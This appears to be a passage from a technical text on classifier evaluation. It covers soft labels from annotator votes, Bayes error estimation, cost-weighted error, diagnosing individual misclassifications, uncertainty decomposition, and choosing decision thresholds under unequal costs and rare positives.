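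Accuracy doesn't always improve. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on top of fixed, pretrained models for three tasks.

| Dataset | Votes per case | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Fall in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (language inference) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
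| Ambiguous photographs from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

Only the accuracy gain on ChaosNLI was statistically significant, while KL divergence fell significantly on all three. (The paper gives 32% as the average fall, but that is the figure for the photographs. The average of the three is about 20%.)

Even the gain on ChaosNLI may depend on the model. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, retrained a whole language model that had already learned natural language inference from other data. The model's accuracy on ChaosNLI was 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

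Kohli also tested label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra labels. It takes some probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all classes. At one setting with three classes, every case gets 80% for the majority label and 10% for each of the others, whether the labellers were unanimous or nearly tied. This trains the model to be less certain about every case without showing it which cases are ambiguous. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the labellers' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and at most 0.49 with label smoothing at the five strengths tested. Ten labellers per case were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but the correlation needed 20 to 50.

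### Estimating the Bayes error from votes

Vote shares can also help a developer estimate the Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues use the earlier formula, the mean of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of positive votes. For four cases with positive shares of 100%, 90%, 70% and 60%, the estimate is (0 + 10 + 30 + 40)/4, or 20%. The calculation doesn't require a trained model or the inputs, so a hospital could use its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any patient's records.

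With few labellers, the estimated minority share tends to be too low. Suppose the true split on a case is 70 to 30. Three labellers all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%, which gives an estimate of zero. In the other 63% of panels, one labeller disagrees with the other two, so the estimate is one third. The expected estimate is therefore 0.63 × 1/3, or 21%, compared with a true value of 30%.

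| Labellers | Expected estimate, true split 70–30 | Expected estimate, true split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 28.8% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 50% |

A small panel of labellers tends, by chance, to be less divided than the population it came from, so a Bayes error estimated from its votes is too low on average. Fifty labellers almost remove this bias for a 70–30 case but not for an even split, where any departure from 25 votes each makes the smaller share too small. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that with m labellers the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m for clear cases, but only to 1/√m for evenly split ones. Datasets with mostly clear cases therefore need fewer votes per case. If the Bayes error is at most 0.05%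 and each case has 50 votes, the estimate is on average at most 0.28 percentage points too low.

In the worked example, the expected estimate of the classifier's Bayes error is 10.2% with panels of three labellers, each with separate noise of 0.5. Larger panels bring the estimate up to 14.8%, which is correct only because the classifier's reading is equally noisy. If all the labellers saw the same noisy photograph, they would always agree and the estimate would be 0%, although 14.8% of their labels would be wrong. The method assumes that the share of people who choose a label equals the probability that the label is correct, and adding labellers doesn't help when that assumption fails.

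### When the votes make a task look too hard

The assumption also fails for CIFAR-10H, but in the other direction. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways, such as animals against artefacts. In all four, a Vision Transformer image classifier had a lower test error than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible.

They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted to the test images. Its error rose when they removed near-copies of training images from the test set, and rose further on newly collected photographs, but stayed below the estimate.

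Ishida and colleagues found a better explanation in how people had labelled the images. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for pictures of each class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove those with wrong labels. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken pictures and had to pick one of ten classes. If 80% of them chose the animal used as the search term, a classifier that gives the same answer is right according to the original label but wrong 20% of the time against a randomly chosen vote. When the team tested the classifier against random votes, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. The estimate was therefore reasonable for predicting the votes but too high for predicting the original labels.

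Ushio and colleagues correct such estimates with isotonic calibration, which combines the vote shares with one original hard label per image:

1. Sort the images by their share of positive votes.
2. Write 1 for each image whose original label is positive and 0 for each of the others.
3. Replace these numbers with the closest sequence that never decreases, measured by squared error.
4. Average the smaller of each new number and 1 minus that number.

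For example, four images might have positive vote shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and original labels of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The vote shares alone give an estimate of 30%. The middle two labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5, and the estimate falls to 25%. Four images are far too few in practice, but the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows, if the vote shares rank the images correctly.

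Soft labels can be perfectly calibrated and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If half of all cases are positive and the inputs separate the classes perfectly, a soft label of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is 0%.

The meaning of a Bayes error estimate also depends on what the hard labels record. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year, for accepting or rejecting papers at a machine-learning conference. They used the reviewers' average scores as soft labels and calibrated them with the final decisions, so the estimate only shows how well the scores predict the committee's decision. Ushio and colleagues describe such a figure as the rate at which an ideal reviewer would wrongly reject good papers or accept bad ones, but the data don't record which papers were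 good.

A classifier whose error rate is below the estimated floor needs checking. Its developers may have tuned it to the test set, the votes may come from a harder task, or the test set may be too small. In the worked example, the error rate on 1,000 random cases has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points around 14.8%, so chance could easily produce a result of 13% but almost certainly not 10%.

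### Near misses and gross errors

Exact accuracy counts every wrong label equally. The worked example's noisy classifier has an accuracy of 85.2%, and so does a classifier that receives the exact severity but, because of a software fault, gives the opposite label in a random 14.8% of cases. Among cases more than one standard deviation from the cut point, the noisy classifier is wrong about 0.5% of the time and the faulty one 14.8% of the time. A clinic would much prefer the noisy classifier but couldn't identify it from exact accuracy.

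When classes are ordered, a developer can also report within-one-class accuracy, the share of cases whose label is correct or one class away. In the earlier example of a 100-point scale with ten classes, measurement error put 22.5% of cases into the wrong class, but always a neighbouring one, so within-one-class accuracy was 100%.

Counting a prediction as correct if it is within one class of the label is too lenient when there are few classes. With three, a classifier that always chooses the middle one scores 100%. With four equally common classes, always choosing the second scores 75%. A developer should therefore report what a classifier would score by always choosing the same class.

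Some cut points also matter more than others. Confusing "pre-plus" with "plus" in a premature baby's eye is an error of one class, but it can affect whether the baby gets treatment. Within-one-class accuracy counts this error as correct, while a separate error rate for that cut point would reveal it.

### Scoring probabilities against the votes

When classes have no order, or developers care about the classifier's confidence, they can compare its probabilities with the vote shares. For the 60–40 comment, classifiers that answer "toxic" with 60% and 99% confidence are equally accurate, but their KL divergences from the votes are 0 and 1.18. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the vote shares, is 0 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

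The usual measure of calibration can rank hard-label and soft-label training in the wrong order, because it treats the majority label as the truth. If 62% of people choose a label and the classifier gives it a probability of 62%, the classifier looks underconfident by this measure. In Kohli's experiment, the average calibration error against majority labels was 0.036 after hard-label training and 0.098 after soft-label training. Against the vote shares, the errors were 0.090 and 0.031, respectively.

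For classifiers with many classes, Peterson and colleagues propose a simpler measure called second-best accuracy, based on the classifier's second guess. Mistaking a dog for a cat is more sensible than mistaking it for a truck. Soft-label training improved second-best accuracy by about 5% on average.

If a classifier is scored against three labellers' votes on a 70–30 case, the recorded share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a classifier that correctly answers 70% never gets a perfect score. Even with many votes, the best score goes to the classifier that most closely copies the labellers, including any prejudice they share.

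### Costs set case by case

A classifier that outputs only labels has no probabilities to compare with the votes. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each case a cost instead and calculate

cost-weighted error = total cost of the misclassified cases / total cost of all cases.

The weighted error rate equals the ordinary error rate if every case has the same weight. When several people have voted on a case, its weight is the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)). A 6–4 split has a weight of 0.34 and a 10–0 vote has a weight of 2.40, so a mistake on the unanimous case counts about seven times as much. When the label comes from a measurement, the weight is the measurement's distance from the cut point.

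| Task | Source of cost | Error rate | Cost-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, simple word-based model | Votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from 130 mmHg | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants, fixed image model | A language model's confidence | 11.7% | 10.4% |

Most of the mistakes on comments were on cases that people disagreed about. For the plants, the two rates are close, so the classifier made many mistakes on cases that had looked clear. But those costs came from a language model, and when Kang and Mussmann checked such ratings on other data, they found only weak or moderate agreement with costs based on human votes.

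If the cost in the worked example is the distance of the severity from 0, the cost-weighted error is

(1 − 1/√(1 + s²)) / 2,

or 5.3% for s = 0.5. The faulty classifier has the same error rate of 14.8%, but its cost-weighted error is also 14.8%, because its mistakes are as common in severe cases as in mild ones.

These costs assume that mistakes on borderline cases do little harm. That is reasonable for a blood pressure of 131, but not for a real threat on which moderators happen to split 6–4. People may also disagree more about comments in an unfamiliar dialect, and the lower cost of errors on those comments would then hide poor performance for the dialect's speakers. Kang and Mussmann recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated in particular groups, and using real costs, such as legal liability, where they exist.

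Using the costs in training made little consistent difference. Giving high-cost cases more weight lowered the cost-weighted error from 4.2% to 3.6% for images of injured turkeys but raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for the plants. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps only when a classifier can predict the costs from its inputs. Another possible reason is that the same threshold can minimize both the error rate and the cost-weighted error. A threshold of 0 does so in the worked example, so the weights cannot improve a well-trained classifier there.

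## Finding out why a case was misclassified

An error rate describes many cases at once, but developers often have to explain a single mistake. Suppose the roadside camera reports "clear" for a photograph whose reference label is "obscured". If visibility was really 100 metres, ordinary noise is an unlikely explanation, because "clear" only begins at 1,000 metres. Perhaps a labeller clicked the wrong button. Perhaps the classifier had learned to recognise fog by the headlights of passing cars, and the road was empty. Or snow covered the lens, and the camera has no label for that. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and a developer can run six tests to tell them apart:

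1. Have people relabel the case without seeing any earlier label.
2. Measure the case again.
3. Retrain the classifier with different random seeds.
4. Alter the suspected cue and leave the rest of the input unchanged.
5. Compare the case with the most similar training cases.
6. Ask whether any label on the list fits.

The first test is to relabel the case, because the classifier may have been right and the original label wrong. The order of the other tests matters less. One test is rarely enough, because different causes can produce the same result.

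### Relabelling and measuring again

If the new labellers agree with the classifier, the reference label is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the case may be borderline or the instructions unclear. If they all confirm the reference label, a slip in the original labelling is unlikely, though a bad photograph can mislead everyone in the same way.

The labellers shouldn't know what the classifier answered. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, describe CATS4ML, a challenge in which ten participants searched a photo collection for images that classifiers were likely to get wrong. One group of raters then judged whether a label, such as "bird" or "lipstick", applied to each image. Another group saw a model's answer and judged whether it was correct. A verdict counted as clear if at least 66% of the raters in a group agreed on it, and otherwise the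 pair counted as disputed. The two groups reached different verdicts on 35.8% of the 8,326 image-label pairs they both judged. Only 15 pairs got a clear yes from one group and a clear no from the other, but 1,886 were disputed in the first group and clear in the second.

Seeing the model's answer may have swayed the second group. But that group also had fewer raters per image, from fewer countries. The researchers had chosen many of the pairs because the first group disagreed about them, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared anyway.

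Measuring a case again tests whether noise caused the error. In the worked example, noise causes every error. The first reading gives the wrong label in 14.76% of all cases, and two independent readings are both wrong in 4.52%. A second reading thus corrects 69% of the errors and repeats the other 31%. With a third reading, 11% of the cases that were wrong at first are wrong all three times, so a repeated error doesn't rule out noise. Repeated readings with the same instrument also can't reveal a constant fault such as a dirty lens, which only a different instrument would show.

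If the second reading gives the right label, noise probably contributed to the error. The threshold may still be in the wrong place, because a badly placed threshold can be so close to a clear case that a tiny fluctuation changes its label.

### Retraining the classifier

Most neural networks start training from random settings and see the training cases in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Changing the seed can change which cases the network gets wrong, even if its accuracy stays the same. Two binary classifiers with error rates of 5% each may agree on every case, or disagree on as many as 10% if they never get the same case wrong.

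Suppose that in the worked example one training run puts the threshold at −0.1 and another puts it at 0.1, instead of 0. Both classifiers have an error rate of 15.0%, but they label every reading between the two thresholds differently, which is 7.1% of cases. These readings are all close to the cut point, but equally accurate models can also disagree about cases far from it if the data contain two cues that usually occur together. One version of the roadside camera might rely on the contrast of distant trees and another on headlights. They would agree on most photographs, but not on one taken on a clear day in a country where cars always have their lights on.

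In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured how often 13 networks disagreed on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The networks differed in random seed, training procedure or design, and their accuracies were between 66% and 71%. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and wrong on 14.3%, and they split on the other 37.5%. If the images had been equally hard and the networks had made mistakes independently, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the images.

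Changing a network's design altered its pattern of errors about as much as random variation in the hardware did. When the researchers kept only the images on which the networks disagreed, many pairs of networks shared no more errors than expected by chance. Users therefore have a reason to care which of several equally accurate models a developer releases.

If a case's label changes between training runs with different seeds, the training data did not determine the label. The case may still be borderline, because a small shift in the decision boundary also changes the labels of borderline cases. The developer therefore needs the relabelling result as well. If the label is wrong in every run, the cause is something the runs share, such as the training data, the reference label or the instrument, rather than the seed.

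*A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) describes a related test, in which the developer adds the misclassified case to the training data with its correct label and retrains the classifier. If the retrained classifier gets the case right, the original data probably had too few examples of that kind. But a flexible model may have memorised the case. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case will almost always pass. The developer should therefore also test the retrained classifier on new cases similar to the added one.

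The retrained classifier may still get the case wrong even though all its training labels are correct. One possible reason is that no rule available to the classifier fits all the data. Another is that such a rule exists but training didn't select it, for instance because of a penalty on complicated rules. Retraining with a weaker penalty shows whether the penalty was the cause.

When no rule fits the training cases, a developer may be unable to tell whether information is missing or a training label is wrong. If two photographs look identical to the classifier but have different labels, one label may be wrong, or the classifier may lack the detail that distinguishes the photographs. Meek shows that no automatic test can settle this in general, and suggests finding the smallest set of training cases that still produces the error, so that a person has few to inspect. He also proves that every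 prediction error comes from mislabelling, missing examples, a failure of training or an inadequate representation. The proof assumes that each case has one correct label, so it leaves out errors that come from a vague standard.

### Cues that merely accompany a class

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels, including cues unrelated to the category's definition. Suppose the clinic in the worked example usually examines its sicker patients on a newer machine, which stamps their records. The stamp appears on the records of 95% of positive patients and 5% of negative ones, and is otherwise unrelated to the reading.

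The stamp multiplies the odds that a patient is positive by 19 (95 divided by 5), and its absence divides them by 19. Without information about the stamp, a reading of 0.92 gives odds of 19 to 1. The best classifier for these data therefore labels a patient positive for any reading above −0.92 if the stamp is present, but only for readings above 0.92 if it is absent. The table shows its error rate at clinics that use their machines differently.

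| Records on which the stamp matches the class | Error rate with the stamp | Error rate using only the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 3.4% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| 5% | 56.5% | 14.8% |

The classifier that uses the stamp makes errors far from the cut point. It misses 12% of patients with a severity of 1.5 and no stamp, while a classifier that used only the reading would miss 0.1% of them. Yet on test data from the first clinic, the classifier that uses the stamp would look far better than the other.

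A classifier can mislabel an animal in a photograph because of the background. *SAGE* (2025) explains how this happens in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The caption "a photo of a landbird" doesn't mention the background, but if most images with such captions show land, the model associates land with landbirds. It may then mislabel a waterbird photographed on land. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), newer systems that answer questions about images have a similar problem, and may report an object that isn't there because it often appears in similar scenes.

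Background sounds can mislead classifiers too. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested audio classifiers that learn each class from one or five examples. Their accuracy fell when the background sounds no longer matched the class, and fell further when the test deliberately paired recordings of one class with the backgrounds of another.

To test a suspected cue, the developer changes only that cue, for instance by replacing the land behind a waterbird with water in an image editor. If the classifier then gives the correct label, the cue probably contributed to the error. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each with short code that checks whether a text contains it. A second language model then edits texts so that researchers can test whether the classifier relies on the pattern.

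A developer can also remove an entire part of the input. *PragMatch* (2026) cites an experiment in which vision-language models answered questions about diagrams better than chance without seeing the diagrams. The questions or answer options must have contained cues to the correct answers.

If editing a cue in an image changes the label, that doesn't prove the classifier relied on the cue, because the edit may have introduced unnatural edges or colours. An equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the image provides a comparison. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) notes that when accuracy falls after a background change, the cause can be confusion between similar classes instead of reliance on the background. If the label stays the same, the classifier may still use the cue, since another cue in the image may be enough to produce that label.

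### When the environment has changed

A classifier can learn a good rule and still fail later because conditions have changed. Suppose a replacement instrument in the worked example gives readings that are always 0.5 too high. The error rate rises from 14.8% to 20.5%. False positives grow from 7.4% to 18.9% of all cases, while false negatives fall from 7.4% to 1.6%. When the misclassified cases are measured again with the new instrument, 55% of the errors recur, up from 31% before the change.

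A single error doesn't show such an imbalance, so the developer should look at other recent errors and check whether anything changed when the errors began. A badly set threshold could produce the same pattern. Measuring a few cases with the old instrument would distinguish the two explanations.

The training cases most similar to the misclassified one can also help explain the error. If none is close, the environment may have changed or the case may belong to an unlisted class. If the closest ones share the case's background but not its true class, a misleading cue is a more likely cause. If near-copies of the case have a different label, either a label is wrong or the input lacks the information needed to separate the classes.

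How close two cases are depends on how the developer measures similarity. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained prediction models on data about white wines and tested whether the models were more uncertain about red ones. They scored each method by the chance that a random red wine would receive a higher uncertainty than a random white wine, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance from the training data, which doesn't use a model's uncertainty, scored 0.98.

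The researchers then compared only those red and white wines that were at similar distances from the training data. The score for distance fell to 0.54, but a classifier trained on examples of both kinds still scored 0.95. The red wines differed in their combinations of features, which the distance measure largely missed. Another problem arises when a neural network measures similarity. Wizgall and colleagues note that a network can represent unfamiliar inputs almost exactly like familiar ones, so an input may appear to have close neighbours in the training data when it has none.

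### Cases that fit no label

In *Known Unknowns*, an undated article from the security company Sophos, Rudd explains why a classifier with a fixed list of labels doesn't detect when none of them fits. It is trained only to separate the listed classes, so it divides all possible inputs among them, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Many classifiers also assign higher confidence to inputs further from the decision boundary, so their confidence can be highest where they have no evidence. In 2017, according to Rudd, many security products labelled a program that just displayed "hello world" as malicious, probably because it was much simpler than any program in their training data.

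Suppose a patient with a different disease produces a reading of 6 in the worked example. The formula gives "positive" a probability of more than 99.99999%, but only about one in 25 million patients from the population in the example would have a reading this high. The class probability doesn't reflect how rare the reading is, because it only compares "positive" with "negative". A rule that withholds a label when confidence is low would not catch the error.

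The sixth test asks people whether any label fits and lets them answer "none of these". If most give that answer, retraining with the same labels cannot produce a correct answer. If they choose a listed label, the case may be an unusual member of its class. Meding and colleagues had eight people rate how oddly objects appeared in 300 ImageNet images. The networks correctly classified 61% of the images where the object appeared normal and 34% of those where it appeared very odd.

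### How much ambiguity explains

Many errors occur on cases that people find clear, although the share varies with the dataset and with how researchers chose the cases. To test whether ambiguity explains why models disagree on ImageNet, Meding and colleagues compared 11 very different models. They called 42.5% of the images "in-between" because the models were neither nearly all right nor nearly all wrong about them. Ambiguity was hardly more common among these images (about 9%) than among all ImageNet test images (8.8%).

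The figures depend on an earlier study in which software flagged 5,440 images as possible label errors and five people checked each one. Meding and colleagues counted an image as ambiguous if at least one of the five dissented. They treated every unflagged image as unambiguous, so the true shares of ambiguous images are probably higher. In a separate experiment that didn't use automatic flags, four people all agreed on 513 of 607 in-between images and disagreed on the other 15%. There is no comparable figure for the other images.

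In ImageNet, ambiguity about which object is the main one may matter more than ambiguity about what an object is. A photograph of a desk may show a computer, a lamp and a cup, all easy to identify, but only one of them counts as the correct label. The networks had an average accuracy of 64% on images where viewers saw a clear main category, compared with 37% where viewers saw none.

Raters disagreed much more on CATS4ML, reaching no two-thirds majority on 38.5% of its 10,668 image-label pairs. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, because the participants had looked for images likely to cause errors. Of the 6,564 pairs on which people agreed, all six models in the study got 710 wrong, or 10.8%. The models were Google image classifiers developed between 2015 and 2022, and current systems may do better.

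Parrish and colleagues also asked raters why the models had been wrong. The table shows how often, across the 710 pairs, at least a quarter of the raters gave each reason. A pair could have several reasons.

| Reason | Pairs | Share of the 710 |
|---|---|---|
| An object of similar shape | 389 | 55% |
| Unusual depiction | 234 | 33% |
| Reliance on the background | 212 | 30% |
| Ambiguous label | 26 | 4% |

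Ambiguity was bound to be rare here because the pairs with no clear majority had already been excluded. The other reasons are the raters' guesses, and nobody changed the backgrounds to see whether the models' answers would change.

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, report that they could explain 80–85% of errors in classifying reviews as positive or negative. They took 60 reviews from each of three datasets, choosing only reviews that every classifier in the study had got wrong. Four evaluators chose a cause for each error, such as sarcasm, mixed opinions or a wrong reference label, and they agreed on a cause for 49 to 51 of the 60 reviews. Two matching votes were enough if the other two evaluators disagreed with each other.

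Evaluators' agreement on a cause doesn't show that it explains the error. Depending on the dataset, they put 25% to 37% of the errors in a category called "incorrect prediction despite available textual cues", which means only that the classifier should have been right. In a second round, they attributed most of these errors to features such as comparisons, negation and references to outside knowledge, but nobody edited a review to check whether those features were the cause. All the classifiers also used text representations from BERT, an older language model, so a weakness in those representations could have caused them to fail together.

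Mixed opinions were the most common cause of error in the product reviews. The researchers had labelled reviews with one or two stars out of five "negative" and those with four or five "positive", leaving out those with three. But a four-star review can still contain a complaint, so reducing a continuous opinion to two labels probably contributed to many of these errors. The evaluators also judged that the reference label was wrong for 33% of the product reviews and for 17% and 7% of the reviews in the two movie datasets. However, they could see both the reference label and the classifier's answer, so this was not blind relabelling.

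### Uncertainty from the case and from the model

Researchers have tried to automate part of the diagnosis by splitting a classifier's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from the case, and an epistemic part, which comes from the model. Better measurements can reduce the aleatoric part, and better training can reduce the epistemic part.

A classifier may output 60% because 60% of such cases are positive or because it was trained on hardly any such cases. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no calculation based only on the predicted probabilities can tell these situations apart.

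The standard method therefore compares several models. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that, for two classes, is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.693 when it gives each class 50%. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the usual definitions:

total uncertainty = entropy of the models' average probability

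case uncertainty = average of the models' entropies

model uncertainty = total uncertainty − case uncertainty.

In each row of the table, four models give an average probability of 50%.

| Probabilities of "positive" | Total | Case | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

If all four models split the probability between labels in the same way, the method attributes the uncertainty to the case. If each model assigns a high probability to one label but the labels differ, it attributes the uncertainty to the models. The method can miss a mistake that the models share. If all four had learned to rely on the clinic's stamp, they could all assign a high probability to the same wrong label, and the method would report almost no uncertainty of either kind.

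Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods of separating case uncertainty from model uncertainty. They used inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true values. Depending on the method, the average correlation with the true values was 0.42 to 0.86 for estimates of case uncertainty and 0.16 to 0.69 for estimates of model uncertainty. Every method estimated the spread of plausible answers better than the model's expected error, which also includes its bias. The models predicted numbers, so the results may differ for classifiers.

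Critics object that the two estimates often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of methods that found a rank correlation of at least 0.88 between them on the CIFAR-10 photographs. This may not be a fault, because unusual cases can be both hard to judge and rare in training. In the data of Wizgall and colleagues, the true case uncertainty and the true spread of plausible answers had an average correlation of 0.42. A better test, which *Not Just How Much, But Where* takes from another paper, is whether the estimate of one kind of uncertainty stays the same when the true amount of the other kind changes. One pretrained model failed this test badly, because its estimate of model uncertainty had a correlation of 0.985 with the true case uncertainty.

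The formula is part of the problem. If four of five models give "positive" a probability of 0% and the fifth gives it 10%, all the uncertainty comes from the fifth model, but the formula attributes 0.065 to the case and only 0.033 to the models. Christensen and colleagues show that when a small group of models is highly confident, case uncertainty must exceed model uncertainty. Adding more models reduces this effect but takes more computing.

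Larger networks tend to be more confident, which makes the problem worse. Christensen and colleagues trained image networks with 4 to 41 million adjustable settings on seven of ten classes, then tested whether uncertainty could reveal images from the other three. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting those images. But model uncertainty fell to about 20% of total uncertainty, and case uncertainty often detected the missing classes better than model uncertainty did, the opposite of what theory predicts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) likewise warns that the measure that works best in practice may not be the one theory recommends.

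A developer has reason to investigate a case when models disagree about it, but agreement between models doesn't show that the case itself caused the error. Information from people can improve the estimate of case uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a text classifier with a separate component trained to estimate this uncertainty. The component's estimates had a correlation of 0.785 with the target. Without the component, the correlation fell to 0.356, and disagreement between models could not make up for the loss.

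## Setting the decision threshold

In the worked example, a threshold of 50% produces the fewest errors, but it is the best choice only if false positives and false negatives do equal harm. In a clinic they rarely do, because a false negative may leave a serious disease untreated, whereas a false positive may put a healthy patient through an afternoon of further tests.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

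Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a miss), and suppose that correct labels cost nothing. If a case has probability p of being positive, labelling it positive is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Labelling it negative has an expected cost of p · C_FN. The positive label is therefore cheaper when p · C_FN is greater than (1 − p) · C_FP, which rearranges to

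p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

The table applies the rule to the worked example with a noise of 0.5. The last two columns are shares of all patients.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Same threshold as a reading | False positives | False negatives |
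|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 9 | 10% | −0.72 | 24.6% | 0.66% |
| 99 | 1% | −1.30 | 37.8% | 0.03% |

At a threshold of 1%, the clinic labels 88% of its patients positive, though only half of all its patients are. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 99, the total loss is about 406 units per 1,000 patients, compared with 7,380 at a threshold of 50%. When the two errors are weighted this unequally, even the best use of a noisy reading is only slightly better than labelling every patient positive, which would give a loss of 500.

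The rule is simple, but applying it often means guessing how bad each error is. For a catastrophe, the expected harm of a miss is the damage multiplied by the probability that the miss leads to it. Suppose a disaster would be 10 billion times as bad as blocking a harmless question, and answering a dangerous question has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. A miss is then 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is about 0.01%. If the chance is one in a billion, a miss is only ten times as bad and the threshold is about 9%. Nobody can measure such small chances, so two careful people may choose thresholds that differ by a factor of about 900.

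The rule also treats all misses as equally bad, although missing a severe case is usually worse than missing a mild one. A developer who can estimate the harm of a negative label at each severity can compare the expected harm of that label with the harm of a false alarm, without first reducing severity to "positive" and "negative".

### When positives are rare

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. Even when both are high, most alarms can be false if positive cases are rare. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9% screens a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 of them, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are correct.

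| Dangerous requests per million | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a developer who tests it on a set where one-tenth of the requests are dangerous will greatly overestimate the share of its alarms that are correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help either. With 100 dangerous requests in a million, the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, while a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

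Even with ten false alarms per hit, the alarms are worth acting on if a miss is more than about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, blocking all 1,099 flagged requests is much better than blocking none, even though it will annoy 1,000 harmless users.

To make half the alarms correct without missing more dangerous requests, the developer would have to raise specificity from 99.9% to 99.99%, which means removing nine out of ten false alarms. When the phenomenon is continuous, these are likely to be hard to remove because many of the harmless requests that get flagged resemble dangerous ones. The same users may also get flagged repeatedly, since a virologist's ordinary questions are closer to the cut point than a cook's.

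### When a good threshold goes wrong

The cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the cases given a probability of 1% are positive. Suppose the clinic's software is set for a noise of 0.25 when the real noise is 0.5, which makes its probabilities too extreme. At a threshold of 50% this does no harm, because the label still changes at a reading of 0. But the software gives a probability of 1% at a reading of −0.60, where 14% of patients are actually positive. With the threshold at 1%, misses rise from 0.03% to 1.1% of patients, and the cost per 1,000 patients rises from 406 to about 1,280, which is more than it would cost to treat everybody without using the classifier.

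A low threshold depends on accurate probabilities in a range where they are hard to check. Of 1,000 cases given a probability of 1%, about ten should be positive, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. If positives are rare, a developer may also need a long time to collect that many cases with confirmed labels.

Even calibrated probabilities become wrong if the share of positives changes. Suppose half of the clinic's patients used to be positive because other doctors had referred them, and the clinic now screens the general public, of whom 10% are positive. If positive patients look the same as before, and so do negative ones, the correction is

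new odds = old odds × (odds of a positive in the new population / odds in the old one).

The odds of being positive were 1 to 1 in the old population and are 1 to 9 in the new one, so the correction divides the software's odds for each patient by 9. A patient to whom the software gives a 50% probability now has a 10% chance of being positive. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the clinic should therefore label a patient positive only when the software's uncorrected probability reaches 90%, which happens at a reading of 0.72.

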